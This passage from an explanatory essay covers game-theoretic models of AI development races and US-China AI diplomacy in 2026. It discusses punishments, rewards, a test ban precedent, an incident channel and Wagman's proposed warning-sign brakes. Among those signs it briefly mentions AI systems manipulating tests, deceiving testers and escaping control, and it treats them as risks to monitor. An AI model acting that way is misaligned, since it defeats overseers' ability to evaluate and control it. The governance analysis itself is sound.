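Han and colleagues then let a safe developer punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher. If the punisher can completely halt its rival only by halting too, and the prize is large enough, safety prevails whenever the risk is above 33%, which covers the whole middle range. If the punisher could halt its rival without slowing down itself, it would win the entire prize, and by the model's formulas safety would prevail even if going fast carried no risk. This would be over-regulation, because developers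 would take precautions that do more harm than good. A developer might also use such a power to sabotage a rival and call it enforcement.

A reward works by making safe developers faster. They might, for example, share staff or knowledge with each other. Han and colleagues find that in several scenarios this speeds up development while keeping it safe. It also avoids over-regulation. But the reward may have to be large. Under the model's formulas, if unsafe developers are 50% faster and the risk is 60%, cooperation has to make safe developers about 80% faster before safety prevails. If the risk is 70%, about 35% is enough. Speeding up development would also partly defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to delay superintelligence.

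*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, a later paper by members of the same group, models a scheme in which developers choose whether to promise to act safely, and those who break the promise are punished. This can avoid punishing developers when speed does little harm. The White House accord is also voluntary, but breaking it carries no legal penalty.

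In this model, as in the game with human players, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, so the model is a weak guide to superintelligence. Stafford and Trager criticise it for assuming that unsafe developers' own failures will eliminate them. The model fits companies racing to sell a risky product better than it fits states racing for dominance. A government could slow down an offending company by law, but slowing down another state would mean withholding chips or sabotaging a project, which may still require force.

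### Are narrower agreements easier to keep?

Downs and colleagues' work on treaties suggests that members have less reason to cheat on an agreement that requires less of them. A narrow agreement can also leave out whatever inspectors cannot check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the arms race continued through underground testing.

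The narrowest AI agreement so far concerns warnings. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent said the dialogue could cover what to do about AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state groups, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

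An incident channel, which governments would use to tell each other about AI accidents and false alarms, requires no threat of force. It would not stop a race in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does not change what a state gains by racing. It could help in a trust dilemma by keeping a false alarm from being mistaken for an attack. News of a serious accident might also persuade the other government that the danger is real.

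But a government has to be willing to use the channel. Reporting an accident is embarrassing and may reveal how advanced a secret system is. The Soviet Union lied for years about the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

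### What happened in November?

The two governments disagree about which meeting was the first. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first AI dialogue took place during trade talks in September. The Trump administration described the November meeting as the first. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave the date of the next round as the 27th. Neither government seems to have published an account of that round, so it is unclear whether it took place or produced anything.

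Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The leaders also have an unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The governments also haven't decided what counts as a major operation or how much human involvement is enough. A promise that vague is easy to keep, and it would be hard to prove that either side had broken it.

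### Brakes that do not depend on trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, does not expect the two countries to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI, but she thinks neither would benefit from losing control of it. She therefore argues that they could agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause if those signs appeared.

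Wagman's warning signs include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and unusual increases in computing power. The brakes would apply when these signs showed capabilities advancing faster than safeguards, and before a model could escape control. Since perfect verification is impossible, she wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough that complying is in each side's interest.

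Shared warning signs can help when each state doubts that the other fears the danger, a problem that trust alone does not solve. In an earlier example, two states both put the danger, c, at 3 but raced anyway, because each thought the other might put it at only 1. A warning that both had agreed to take seriously could show each that the other had reason to be afraid. Once both know that c is 3, each needs to be 53% confident that the other will hold back before it will hold back too. An expected penalty of 1 for racing alone would lower the threshold to 40%, and sanctions might be enough to impose a penalty that large.

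The states would give up little until the warning signs appeared, which makes the agreement easier to sign. But it would be tested most when the prize was closest. If the gap between first and second place had doubled by then, accelerating would bring a gain of 3.2, and even with c at 3 neither state would hold back without a penalty. Measures that worked well when the danger was clear and the prize modest could fail in a race for dominance, and the states would again have to decide whether to use force.

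Some warning signs are also easier for outsiders to check than others. A rival may notice a large increase in computing power, but not how much research an AI system is doing or whether a model has tried to deceive its testers. Wagman points out that independent evaluators inside companies solve this problem within the laboratory, but not between strategic rivals. An agreement could begin with the signs that both sides can observe, though a breakthrough that needs little computing power may not produce them.

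Some evidence suggests that even Wagman's proposal is close to the most that the United States and China would accept. Trump has already rejected a slowdown, and Washington announced its new chip rule three days before he met Xi. Bessent told an audience in November that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says the two sides may prefer to start with something easier, such as agricultural trade, where early results could build trust.

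This is a fair description of late 2026, but a bad scare could change what governments will accept. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.
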